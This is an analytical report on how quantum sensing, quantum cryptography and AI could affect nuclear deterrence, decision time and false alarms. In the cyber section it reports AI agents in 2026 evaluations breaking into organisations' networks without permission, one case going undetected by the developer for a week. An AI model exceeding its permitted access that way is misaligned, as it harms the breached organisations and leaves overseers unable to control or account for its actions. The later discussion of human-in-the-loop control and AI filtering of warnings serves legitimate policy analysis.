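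A narrow strait is a more realistic place for magnetic detection. Fifty sensors with a range of one kilometre could form a line across 100 kilometres of shallow seabed. Li and colleagues simulated a seabed network at a depth of 24 metres, in which 72 to 288 sensors tracked a small surface vessel. Sensors that measured the field's direction as well as its strength tracked the vessel more than three times better than those that measured only strength. Because this was a simulation with a target in shallow water, it is weak evidence about detecting a missile submarine in the deep ocean. But it suggests that planners could monitor a harbour approach with fewer sensors than they might expect.

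According to Krelina, China has indicated plans for magnetometer arrays along the coast of the South China Sea. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) describes China's wider "Transparent Oceans" initiative but calls his conclusions tentative because little information is public.

AI can help by learning the patterns of the background noise and subtracting them. If software reduced the noise from 100 pT to 10 pT, the detection range for a submarine would roughly double, from 460 metres to one kilometre. That would help a helicopter crew that already knows roughly where to look, but it would help little in a search of the open ocean.

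AI may help more in sonar, where the problem is often too much data. In RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024), the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal argues that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but more and messier data than people can sort through. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that of the technologies in this debate, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, could improve detection. Sanchez expects gradual improvement and considers a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. His evidence on AI comes from unclassified research, so a secret advance in sonar could prove him wrong. Secret research is less likely to overturn the case against long-range magnetic detection, which rests on the physics of how a dipole's field weakens with distance.

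### Navigation and timing

Quantum technology could also help submarines hide. A submerged submarine cannot receive satellite navigation signals, so it uses an inertial system, which measures every acceleration and turn and adds them up to estimate the boat's position. Small errors accumulate. If the estimated speed is wrong by one centimetre per second, the position will be off by 864 metres after a day and about 26 kilometres after a month. The crew must eventually correct the estimate, often by coming close enough to the surface to receive a satellite signal, which makes the boat easier to find.

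Quantum devices offer two remedies. A quantum inertial sensor uses laser pulses to split a cloud of very cold atoms into two paths and bring them back together. Acceleration changes the pattern the atoms form when they meet, and the device measures this change with less drift than a mechanical sensor. Magnetic navigation instead corrects the inertial system using a map of the magnetism of Earth's crust. A magnetometer records small variations in that magnetism, and software matches them to the map to find the position.

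Magnetic navigation has had the more striking field trials. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (2025), by Muradoglu and colleagues, reports air and ground trials in which their system determined its position more accurately than a high-grade inertial system. *Field validation of GNSS-independent positioning enhancement using a wearable ultra-stable quantum magnetometer* (2026) reports a field test of satellite-free positioning with a wearable device.

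Magnetic navigation would be harder for a missile submarine. It patrols for months, its steel hull disturbs the magnetometer, and the magnetic rocks may lie several kilometres below it. It also needs a good map of its patrol area. Krelina writes that quantum navigation cannot be jammed, spoofed or detected, which is fair for a system that transmits nothing and receives no radio signal. But a wrong or outdated map would mislead a magnetic system without any jamming. The same maps can also help a rival find the submarine, since knowing the normal field makes it easier to spot the distortion the submarine causes.

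The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) suggests that quantum navigation might help stability by offsetting improvements in detection. At a meeting described in UNIDIR (2026), experts said that it could let submarines stay submerged longer, but that there was little evidence from operations. Better navigation could also make missiles more accurate when satellite signals fail, which would help a state retaliate but would also help it destroy a rival's silos in a first strike.

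Clocks are the most mature quantum technology. An atomic clock keeps time by locking a signal to the frequency at which atoms absorb radiation, which is the same for every atom of a given kind. Navigation satellites carry such clocks, and military networks use satellite signals to synchronize their equipment. If an enemy jams those signals, each site has to rely on its local clock, and a better clock would keep the sites synchronized for longer.

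A clock error can make nuclear warning software mistake one missile for two. A long-range missile travels at about seven kilometres per second for much of its flight, so if the clocks at two radar sites differed by one second, their reports could place it at two points about seven kilometres apart. Ordinary atomic clocks already prevent errors of that size, so newer ones would mainly help networks that lose satellite timing for days or weeks.

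### Sending keys with single photons

Quantum key distribution (QKD) gives two parties a shared secret key, which they use to encrypt messages in the ordinary way. In the best-known method, the sender encodes each bit in the polarisation of a photon, choosing at random between two ways of encoding it. The receiver also chooses at random how to measure each photon. They then compare their choices over an open channel and keep only the bits for which these matched. An eavesdropper has to guess how to measure each photon, and measuring it the wrong way disturbs it. If the eavesdropper intercepts every photon and sends on a replacement, about a quarter of the bits that the two parties keep will disagree. They can detect this by comparing a sample of those bits, and then discard the key.

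Quantum key distribution (QKD) is attractive because the secrecy of the key does not depend on a mathematical problem remaining hard. Someone who records the encrypted messages today cannot work out the key later with a quantum computer. UNIDIR calls QKD one of the most mature quantum technologies, and several nuclear-armed states are testing it. In March 2025, *Nature* published an experiment in which China's Jinan-1 satellite helped ground stations in Beijing and South Africa, 12,900 kilometres apart, establish shared keys. In June 2025, according to Krelina, India's defence ministry announced secure communication using entangled photons over more than a kilometre of open air.

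The US National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless advises against using QKD for national security systems unless its makers overcome several limitations. QKD does not establish who is at the other end of the link, so users need a separate way to authenticate each other. It requires special equipment, and real devices can leak information in ways the theory leaves out. Long links usually rely on relays that hold the keys, so anyone who controls a relay can read the traffic. The satellite in the Chinese experiment was such a relay. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also declined to endorse QKD for government or military use.

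The NSA's remaining objection is that eavesdropping spoils the keys, so an attacker can cut off the supply just by listening. Spoiling the keys protects secrecy but may delay an order, which is an especially poor tradeoff for a nuclear command network because it must always be able to deliver one. Users could keep a reserve of keys, but a long enough attack would exhaust it.

UNIDIR describes a Purdue University experiment that connected QKD to a nuclear reactor's controls and suggested that QKD could work where delays must be short. A reactor is a fixed site that engineers can connect with optical fibre, so the closest match in nuclear command would be a link between two permanent headquarters. QKD would do little for a submerged submarine, which receives orders by very-low-frequency radio and can load secret keys in port before it leaves.

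### Breaking encryption and replacing it

Two people who have never met can communicate securely with public-key encryption. Each publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a matching private key to decrypt it. In RSA, a widely used version, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Anyone who found the two primes could calculate the private key, but ordinary computers would need far too long to find them.

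Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, turns the search for a number's factors into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, the factors of 15 can be found using the powers of 7. When 7, 49, 343 and 2,401 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, after which the pattern repeats. The pattern's length is four, and half of that is two, so the next step is to calculate 7², which is 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For a number with more than 600 digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it can make the possible patterns interfere so that measuring the result is likely to give the right length.

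The obstacle is that qubits lose their state easily, which causes errors, so engineers would have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable one. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that a computer with 20 million noisy qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney lowered this estimate to fewer than one million qubits running for less than a week. Most of the reduction came from better methods, so the danger can move closer even when hardware does not improve. In July 2025, Krelina put the largest superconducting machines at hundreds of reliable qubits, and UNIDIR noted in May 2026 that no machine could yet break current encryption.

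Such a machine would threaten some parts of nuclear command more than others. Launch orders can use symmetric encryption, in which sender and receiver already share a secret key. Shor's algorithm does not break this encryption, and a long enough key should keep it safe against known quantum attacks. Intelligence reports, diplomatic messages and the digital signatures that show where a software update came from are more likely to rely on public-key methods. If an attacker could forge such a signature, a warning computer might accept altered software as genuine.

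The quantum threat to secrecy also begins earlier than the threat to authentication. A rival can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer exists, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". UNIDIR considers this particularly serious for nuclear systems, whose operational data may stay sensitive for decades. A signature only has to resist forgery for as long as someone relies on it, so a future ability to forge signatures would not affect orders that crews have already carried out. Governments therefore need to protect long-lived secrets first, even if they expect a quantum computer to be many years away.

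The main remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its first standards for it in 2024. A NIST draft that November proposed discouraging 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and prohibiting it after 2035. NSA guidance from December 2024 requires most new equipment for national security systems, which include military command systems, to support the new methods from January 2027. The US government's overall target date for the change is 2035. Under Britain's timetable, organisations should finish planning by 2028, make the most urgent changes by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035.

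Switching to new encryption by these dates cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied. A report sent with old encryption in 2034 that must stay secret for 25 years would need to resist decryption until 2059. UNIDIR's experts also warned that nuclear systems are complex and will probably change slowly. Replacing an algorithm on an office computer may take one update, while a radio in a missile silo may need new hardware and months of testing to show that it still delivers genuine orders. The new methods are also younger than RSA, and someone may yet find a weakness in one of them, so engineers need to be able to replace them too.

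### If submarines become easier to find, or seem to

Second-strike capability depends on whether an attacker could find every submarine at sea at the same time. Suppose a rival has a 70 per cent chance of tracking any one boat. If a state has one boat on patrol, as Britain normally does, that is also the rival's chance of tracking its entire force at sea. If there are four boats and the chances are independent, the rival's chance of tracking all four is 24 per cent. The chances may not be independent, because a technical advance or a stolen set of patrol routes could expose several boats at once. Even so, better detection would threaten small fleets well before large ones.

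The attacker would also have to keep track of every boat until its weapons arrived. Coy notes that missile submarines can travel at up to 20 knots, so a boat could move 37 kilometres in the hour after it was last detected. Stefanick (2025) argues from geographic and oceanographic limits that new technology is more likely to protect missile submarines over long periods than to threaten them. Drones and sensors that look for submarines can also help a country find vessels that are following its own submarines.

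As with AI reconnaissance, mistaken beliefs could do harm long before any of this technology worked. Leaders who wrongly thought that a rival had found their submarines might keep boats in defended waters near home, allow commanders to launch without further orders or, in a crisis, feel pressure to launch early. Bianco and Paul (2024) write in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* that when a state's command system seems vulnerable, the state loses confidence that it can retaliate, and its rival may grow bolder. Their analysis is about command systems, but the same reasoning applies to submarines.

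The opposite mistake is even more dangerous, because a government that wrongly believed it could track every enemy submarine might think a first strike would succeed. A run of successful exercises could encourage this belief, especially if they were held in familiar waters or the searchers had some idea where to look. The other side might not know about the belief and so have no reason to correct it.

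Krelina warns against exaggerating future detection and against underestimating how well submarines can adapt. A shared technical assessment could remove some of the exaggeration. Without revealing anything about their own submarines, rival states could agree that a magnetic dipole's field falls with the cube of distance, and that satellites therefore cannot detect submarines magnetically. Agreeing on a detection range would be much harder, because states would need the magnetic moment of each type of submarine and the noise left after the best signal processing. These are among the figures navies have most reason to keep secret.

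## How shorter decision time raises the risk of accidental war

A mistaken belief about a rival's forces is less dangerous when leaders have time to correct it. Decision time is the time between a usable warning and the last moment when leaders can still carry out a chosen response. For an American president who hears of a missile attack, it ranges from about twenty minutes to none. Many writers expect AI to shorten it further, while others expect AI to restore some of it.

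### Accidental, inadvertent and unauthorised

An accidental war starts with a false alarm, a malfunction or an error, such as when a president orders retaliation for an attack that is not happening. An inadvertent war results from deliberate acts that escalate in ways nobody intended. For example, one side might bomb a radar to protect its aircraft, and the other might conclude that its nuclear warning system is under attack. Unauthorised use means that someone without the authority to order a nuclear strike carries one out.

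Specialists use these labels differently. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) calls a launch in response to a false alarm "inadvertent" and groups "accidental" launches with unauthorised ones, as failures of the safeguards on the weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, treats a leader's response to bad information as a form of "leadership decision escalation". If two governments promised to prevent accidental launches, one might mean locks on warheads and the other checks on warning data.

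Leaders who have more time to decide are better able to find the error behind a false alarm. Locks on the weapons do not help in that case, because a president who believes the alarm has both the codes and the authority to launch. Short decision time can also lead to inadvertent war, because leaders have less opportunity to ask what a rival meant by an attack. It can make unauthorised use more likely too, if a state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes gives field commanders the power to launch. McDonnell and colleagues think states that fall behind in AI might delegate that power.

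### Where the minutes go

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, estimates how long each step of the American warning procedure took. The estimates are for Cold War equipment, but missiles still take about as long to arrive. The table applies Marsh's estimates to an intercontinental missile and to one fired from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore. India and Pakistan publish no such timetable, so the last column is only illustrative and applies the fastest American times to a missile flying between Islamabad and Delhi.

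| Step (minutes) | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile | Islamabad–Delhi (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flight | 30 | 12 | about 6 |
| Satellite detects the launch and a ground station reports it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Computers judge whether it is a threat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A radar confirms it | 3–7 | 3–7 | 3 |
| NORAD's commander assesses it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crews carry out a launch order | 3–6 | 3–6 | 3 |
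| Left for the leader | 14–21 | 0–3 | none |

McDonnell and colleagues allow 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order, which would leave the president only 5 to 19 minutes to decide how to respond to an intercontinental missile. If the missile comes from a submarine, that time can run out before the president hears of the launch. The United States and Russia nevertheless keep hundreds of weapons ready to launch on warning of an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

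The six-minute figure for South Asia is roughly how long a projectile launched at 45 degrees would take to travel the 690 kilometres between the two capitals. The exact result is a little more than six minutes, ignoring air resistance and the time the engine burns. The political scientist Nathan Orlando, as summarised by the Russian outlet RTVI, writes that advanced hypersonic weapons could cut the time for nuclear decisions to as little as three minutes. At such distances, launch on warning is barely possible, even with sensors as good as the American ones. The pressure instead falls on decisions leaders make before any missile is launched, such as whether to disperse launchers or fit warheads to missiles.

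Leaders can gain decision time by accepting weaker evidence. Barrett and colleagues compare firing on a report from one type of sensor with waiting until a satellite and a radar agree. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), the most likely decision time for a Russian leader facing intercontinental missiles is 16 minutes with one type of sensor and 11 with two. They assume that the United States and Russia both wait for two types in calm periods and act on one in a crisis. A longer decision time is not always safer, because the extra minutes may come from not waiting for radar confirmation.

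### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers called the sensor sites, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes, but fighters had already taken off by then.

On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts over the circuits that would report a real attack. These messages should have shown zero missiles, but a failed computer chip inserted random digits. Officers recognised the error within minutes because the numbers made no sense and the sensors showed no launches. Engineers took longer to find the cause, and the false warnings returned three days later.

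RTVI recounts that on 26 September 1983, sunlight on clouds set off a Soviet missile alarm, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov saw a report that five missiles were within 20 minutes of Soviet territory. He judged within minutes that the alarm was false, because a real first strike would have used far more missiles. He could be sure only when the missiles failed to arrive. Orlando believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed the warning on. That is speculation, because they would still have had to decide whether to believe it. Barrett and colleagues compare the incident to an American alarm that never reached the president.

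On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway that looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights, but Norway's notice of the launch had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin received the alert through his nuclear briefcase, and within minutes operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. To recognise the error, they needed to know what the rocket was and where it was going. A second sensor would not have exposed the error, because the rocket was real.

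In each case people corrected the error with information from outside the faulty part of the system, such as a phone call to a radar site, the implausible size of an attack or the path of a rocket. These four cases cannot show how often such checks would fail, since a failure might have ended in war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, and specialists still dispute how close many of them came.

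### An illustrative model of unresolved alarms

A false alarm becomes most dangerous if nobody has identified it as false when decision time runs out. The following model is illustrative, with round numbers. Suppose that the time needed to resolve an alarm varies at random around a mean of y minutes and follows an exponential distribution, so that an open alarm has the same chance of being resolved in each new minute. The share still unresolved after w minutes is

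P = e^(−w/y)

If alarms take a mean of 3 minutes to resolve, 3.6 per cent remain unresolved after 10 minutes. If decision time falls from 10 minutes to 5, that share rises about fivefold, to 18.9 per cent. If AI also halves the mean time to resolve an alarm, to 1.5 minutes, the share returns to 3.6 per cent. In this model, the share depends on the ratio of the two times, so a shorter decision time does not raise it if officers can resolve alarms proportionately faster.

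A more sensitive warning system could leave more alarms unresolved by producing more of them, even if each is as likely to be resolved as before. If 3.6 per cent go unresolved, 100 alarms a year leave about four unresolved, and 200 leave about seven. Barrett and colleagues report that the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. Duty officers hold these calls when a sensor indicates a possible launch. Each year, either none or two of them led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders.

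The model probably overstates the benefit of AI, because some real alarms are harder to resolve than others. Suppose that 95 per cent of them average 2 minutes and the other 5 per cent average 22 minutes. The overall mean is still 3 minutes, and 3.8 per cent remain unresolved after ten. If AI halves the time for the easy alarms but not the hard ones, the mean falls by almost a third, but 3.2 per cent still remain unresolved after ten minutes. A developer could truthfully advertise the shorter average even though the danger had hardly changed. A useful test would measure how many alarms remain unresolved at the deadline, especially those that do not resemble the training data.

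### What the early risk models can support

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that if the superpowers launched on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. The exponential model can give a similar figure. A 30-day crisis at 150 conferences a year would bring about 12 alarms. If each had a 5.5 per cent chance of staying unresolved, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm would be about 50 per cent. With a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes, a 5.5 per cent chance corresponds to a decision time of about ten minutes.

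The weak step in the argument is from an unresolved alarm to war. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference as a false alarm and for assuming automatic retaliation if a conference stayed open too long. NORAD also called these conferences for test launches and natural events, and counted a false alarm only when a display wrongly showed missiles heading for territory the United States defended. Marsh attributed the rising number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new rules for calling them. Even so, she concluded that launching on a warning from one type of sensor would make accidental war significantly more likely than waiting for warnings from two.

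Barrett and colleagues also account for the chance that a crisis occurs and the chance that leaders would choose to fire. They use the same exponential formula, with 3.5 minutes as the most likely value for the mean resolution time. Their estimate of the annual probability of a US or Russian launch on a false alarm has a mean of 2 per cent and a median of 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent.

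That estimate depends heavily on how likely a leader is to launch on a convincing false warning, which nobody knows. For crises, Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods, they use a distribution with an average of one third, based on the single case of 1995. If leaders would launch on only one such warning in a hundred, the estimated risk would be about 30 to 50 times lower.

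Comparisons between policies are more useful, because the unknown probability affects the estimate for each policy. In the same model, the median annual risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. This result supports the view that more decision time reduces the risk, but it does not establish how large the risk is.

Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the chance of nuclear war over the 66 years he studied at more than 50 per cent, equivalent to a constant risk of about 1 per cent a year. His estimate also covers wars that begin with a crisis or a conventional conflict, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure for false alarms. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, sees promise in the method but warns that experience from nuclear power and spaceflight is hard to apply to deterrence.

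### Why the same alarm can mean different things

How far leaders should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Bayes' rule combines the two:

belief in an attack = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the probability of an attack before the alarm, d is the chance that the system detects a real attack and f is the chance that it reports one when there is none. In an illustrative system, d is 99.9 per cent and f is 0.1 per cent. If p is 1 in 100,000, as it might be on a quiet day, ten million such days would produce about 100 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so an alarm would mean only a 1 per cent chance of attack. If p is 1 in 100, as leaders might believe in a grave crisis, 10,000 such days would produce about 100 true alarms and 10 false ones, so an alarm would raise their estimate of the chance of attack to 91 per cent.

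Leaders thus have good reason to wait in one case and strong reason to believe the alarm in the other, even though the equipment works equally well in both. Nobody can measure p, so analysts have to estimate it from intelligence and judgement. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, an alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack, but an analyst who overstated p tenfold would report 91 per cent. Even an AI system unconnected to missile sensors can cause this error by making ordinary military movements look like preparations for war.

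American procedure once included a rough version of this reasoning. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a tense period, intelligence already counted as one of the two, so a single false sensor report could complete the warning. Taking a rival's behaviour into account is reasonable, but it makes a sensor error most persuasive when leaders are also most afraid to wait.

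### Two sensors that share one program

Confirmation by a second sensor is the main protection against this. On the quiet day, one alarm meant a 1 per cent chance of attack. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also reports missiles, that chance rises to about 91 per cent, because two independent sensors that each err once in 1,000 times will err together only once in a million.

Now suppose that the same AI program processes data from both sensors, and that 1 per cent of each sensor's errors come from a fault in that program. Shared errors occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Independent coincidences add about one in a million, so false double alarms become about eleven times as common. On the quiet day, two alarms would justify only about 48 per cent confidence that the alarms were real. Officers who still assumed that the sensors were independent would put the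 figure at 91 per cent.

Each sensor would still pass a test that allowed one error in 1,000. Testers would find the problem only by looking for cases where both sensors failed together, and at 1 in 100,000 those are too rare for an ordinary trial to reveal. They could instead corrupt the data going into the shared program and see whether both outputs went wrong.

Separate programs can also form a shared layer. Two classifiers trained on the same simulated launches may make the same mistake. Software may also use a satellite report to set where a radar looks and how faint an echo it accepts, so an error in the report makes a false radar detection more likely. The chip that failed in 1980 was an older kind of shared layer, since it affected messages about all the sensors at once. Officers caught the failure by checking the sensors directly.

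According to Marsh, satellites and coastal radars sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four main command posts, so each could compare its own calculation with NORAD's. This was a useful precaution, but if all four posts ran the same AI model, their calculations might all contain the same error. Keeping one route from sensor to officer free of the shared software would preserve more of the protection, but it would require maintaining an older system beside the new one.

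### When AI could lengthen decision time

AI may shorten some of the steps that use up a missile's flight time, although it does not change how long an existing missile takes to arrive. Marsh pointed out that, with computers in general, every minute saved in processing leaves another minute for the decision. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could detect preparations for an attack earlier, assess an attack more thoroughly and pass orders to crews faster. They also suggest it could help weapons and communications survive, so leaders would feel less need to fire before losing them.

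Software can save only limited time once a missile is in flight. In Marsh's timetable, the longest step before the decision is the three to seven minutes spent waiting for the missile to come over a radar's horizon, which software cannot shorten. Halving all the other steps would give the president between 3 and 4.5 more minutes to decide in the case of an intercontinental missile. For a submarine-launched missile, it would increase the decision time from 0–3 minutes to 0.5–6 minutes. Fully automating the NORAD commander's judgement would save only 30 seconds, a small benefit for removing a human check.

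Decision-makers can gain more time before a launch than after one. McDonnell and colleagues recall that at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, at least 36 hours passed between an American aircraft photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and senior officials hearing of it. Software that found the missiles in the photographs sooner would have given those officials many more hours to deliberate and made their decision less dependent on a few minutes of sensor data.

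AI might also resolve false alarms faster. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. She also suggests using AI to compare a launch's heat signature with those of known missiles and to monitor sensors for unusual readings that point to a fault. Sensor monitoring might have helped in 1980. In 1995, software might have recognised a research rocket if its training data had included similar rockets. Agahi describes projects and possibilities, so her account does not show how much time such tools save in service.

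A rival's use of AI can shorten the time a state has to make decisions. Agahi writes that AI significantly reduced the time American forces needed for targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. A state facing a faster campaign has less time to work out what is under attack and why. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who hears that one nuclear base is under attack and believes that AI-enabled weapons could destroy the country's defences within minutes. That leader might fire before learning whether the attack extended any further, even if the rival's weapons were less capable than the leader believed.

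McDonnell and colleagues warn that competition could leave every side with less time to decide, if each speeds up because it expects the others to. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also expects AI-enabled warfare to compress the time for human judgement. In *AI and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) presents a fictional scenario in which a collision between a Taiwanese patrol boat and a Chinese autonomous vessel leads to a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. The scenario illustrates how such a spiral could work but provides no evidence of how likely one is.

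These arguments apply under different conditions. AI lengthens decision time if it speeds up routine processing or gives earlier warning of preparations, and if commanders leave the saved time for the leader to use. This gain is more reliable when a state's forces can survive an attack, because its leaders can then use the extra minutes to wait. AI shortens decision time if it helps a rival attack faster, makes retaliatory forces seem easier to destroy, or leads commanders to expect an answer as soon as the computer produces one. Both can happen at once if AI saves minutes in the warning centre but removes hours of decision time from the conventional war that comes before the alarm. McDonnell and colleagues reached no conclusion about the net effect, and the available evidence does not support one.

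Part of a state's decision time depends on what its rivals build, so it cannot secure that time just by buying better software. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, add that leaders rarely decide on technological grounds alone. A president with ten extra minutes may still act immediately out of anger or fear.

### Automated cyber exchanges

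A missile takes at least a few minutes to reach its target, but cyber operations have no such minimum. Within seconds, an intruding program can move through a network and defensive software can block it, before anyone on either side knows an exchange has begun.

Such an exchange could disrupt nuclear warning without anyone intending it. A program searching a rival's conventional network for intelligence might enter a system that also carries data from a warning radar. If defensive software detected the intruder and disconnected the system, the warning centre would lose the radar's signal. Barrett and colleagues quote an account that NORAD took the threat of sabotage seriously enough to count an unexplained sensor outage in a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. They also quote a description of Russian doctrine that allows leaders to consider a first strike if someone attacks key parts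 of the warning or command systems. The defending side's officers might blame the enemy for an outage that their own software caused.

If those officers then raised the alert level, the other side would probably notice. An essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how the rival can then take precautions of its own, which seem to confirm the original false alarm. Automated cyber defence could start that sequence sooner and with less human involvement, although later steps, such as moving bombers or submarines, would still take hours.

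AI agents have already attacked computer networks they had no permission to enter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), reported similar breaches by Anthropic's models. The agents in these cases were civilian systems in badly contained tests, so the breaches show little about how often a military agent would do the same.

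The week's delay matters more for nuclear risk. A government that learned of an intrusion into its warning network might ask its rival whether it was responsible. Even over a working hotline, the rival could honestly deny it and be wrong, because its officials might not yet know what their own agents had done.

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would prevent AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. To work in the radar case, a firebreak would have to cover defence as well as attack. A state could let its software raise an alarm about an intruder but require a person to approve disconnecting any warning sensor. Waiting for approval would give the intruder longer to do damage, so the state would accept a greater risk of sabotage in return for a smaller risk of creating its own false alarm.

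## What human control over nuclear decisions can mean

If software can disconnect a warning sensor only after a person approves, specialists say there is a "human in the loop" for that action. Governments use the same phrase in pledges about nuclear weapons. The phrase applies only to a single action, so a state can truthfully say that a human is in the loop for a launch order even if software has shaped everything that person knows about the situation.

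### In, on and out of the loop

An air-defence battery can work in three ways. With a human in the loop, the computer picks out a target but fires only if an operator approves. With a human on the loop, the computer fires by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it in time. With humans out of the loop, the computer fires and nobody can intervene.

The middle option, keeping a human "on the loop", is hard to apply to nuclear missiles because a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled after launch. A person supervising an automatic launch could stop it only during the launch sequence, which lasts minutes. If the sequence ran too fast for the supervisor to follow, they would have no more control than someone "out of the loop".

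These terms also don't cover what the person knows. Humans control the launch decision if someone with the authority to launch has to make it. They control the information if someone in the chain can find out what evidence supports a warning, whether a source outside the software confirms it, and what the software left out.

Control over starting an action is also separate from control over stopping it. People control the start if the action cannot begin without their order, and they control the end if they decide whether it halts. Full human control means that a person can understand, decide and stop at a named point in the chain, which requires the relevant information as well as control over both the start and the end.

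| Case | Usual label | Launch decision | Information | Starting | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader approves an AI recommendation that nobody can check in five minutes | In the loop | Human | Software | Human | Human, until launch |
| An AI filters out the one report that would have raised doubt | In the loop for the launch, out of it for the filtering | Human | Software | Human | Human, but with no reason to stop |
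| A person switches on an automatic retaliation system | In the loop at the switch, on or out of it afterwards | Human, but made in advance | Software | Human at the switch, software at launch | Human, while someone can reach the switch |
| An AI may cancel a launch but not order one | In the loop for launching, out of it for cancelling | Human, subject to a veto | Depends on the rest of the system | Human | Software can overrule people |

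### An approval that nobody can check

The leader with five minutes has everything except control over the information. "Human in the loop" seems too generous a label for this, although leaders have always relied on reports they could not check themselves. No president could have inspected the computer chip that failed in 1980, but officers could telephone the sensor sites, and they did. In the five-minute case, nobody in the chain can make a similar check before the decision is due.

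An exercise could measure how well a leader catches faulty AI recommendations. Suppose trainers present 20 sound recommendations and 20 faulty ones, and the leader refuses two of each. The leader has blocked a tenth of the faulty recommendations, which is no better than the expected result of refusing a tenth of all the recommendations at random. If the leader instead refused 15 faulty recommendations and two sound ones, the leader's approval would be a real check, even if the leader could not explain how the AI worked. The exercise would test only the kinds of faults that the trainers had thought of.

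### A report that never arrives

A leader who cannot check a recommendation at least knows it has not been checked, but a leader whose AI has filtered out a contrary report may feel well informed and have no reason to ask for more.

A report that a filter leaves out can matter more than anything the leader sees. In the illustrative crisis described earlier, one satellite alarm raised the estimated chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. If an equally good, independent radar then looked for the missiles and found nothing, the estimate would fall back to 1 per cent. But if a filter dropped the radar's result as uninformative, the leader's estimate would stay at 91 per cent.

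This case meets the usual definition of a human in the loop for the launch, and that seems wrong. But a rule against filtering would be unworkable, because no leader could read every sensor report. People filter too, as Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a missile warning to be false. A better rule would have someone other than the leader see what the software discards, starting with anything that contradicts the main warning. That would take time and staff who are free to interrupt.

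### Switching on retaliation in advance

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* explains how Perimeter worked, drawing on Valery Yarynich, who helped build the Soviet-era system. Officials first had to turn it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one, it tried to contact political and military leaders. If it could not reach them, it determined that it was time to retaliate.

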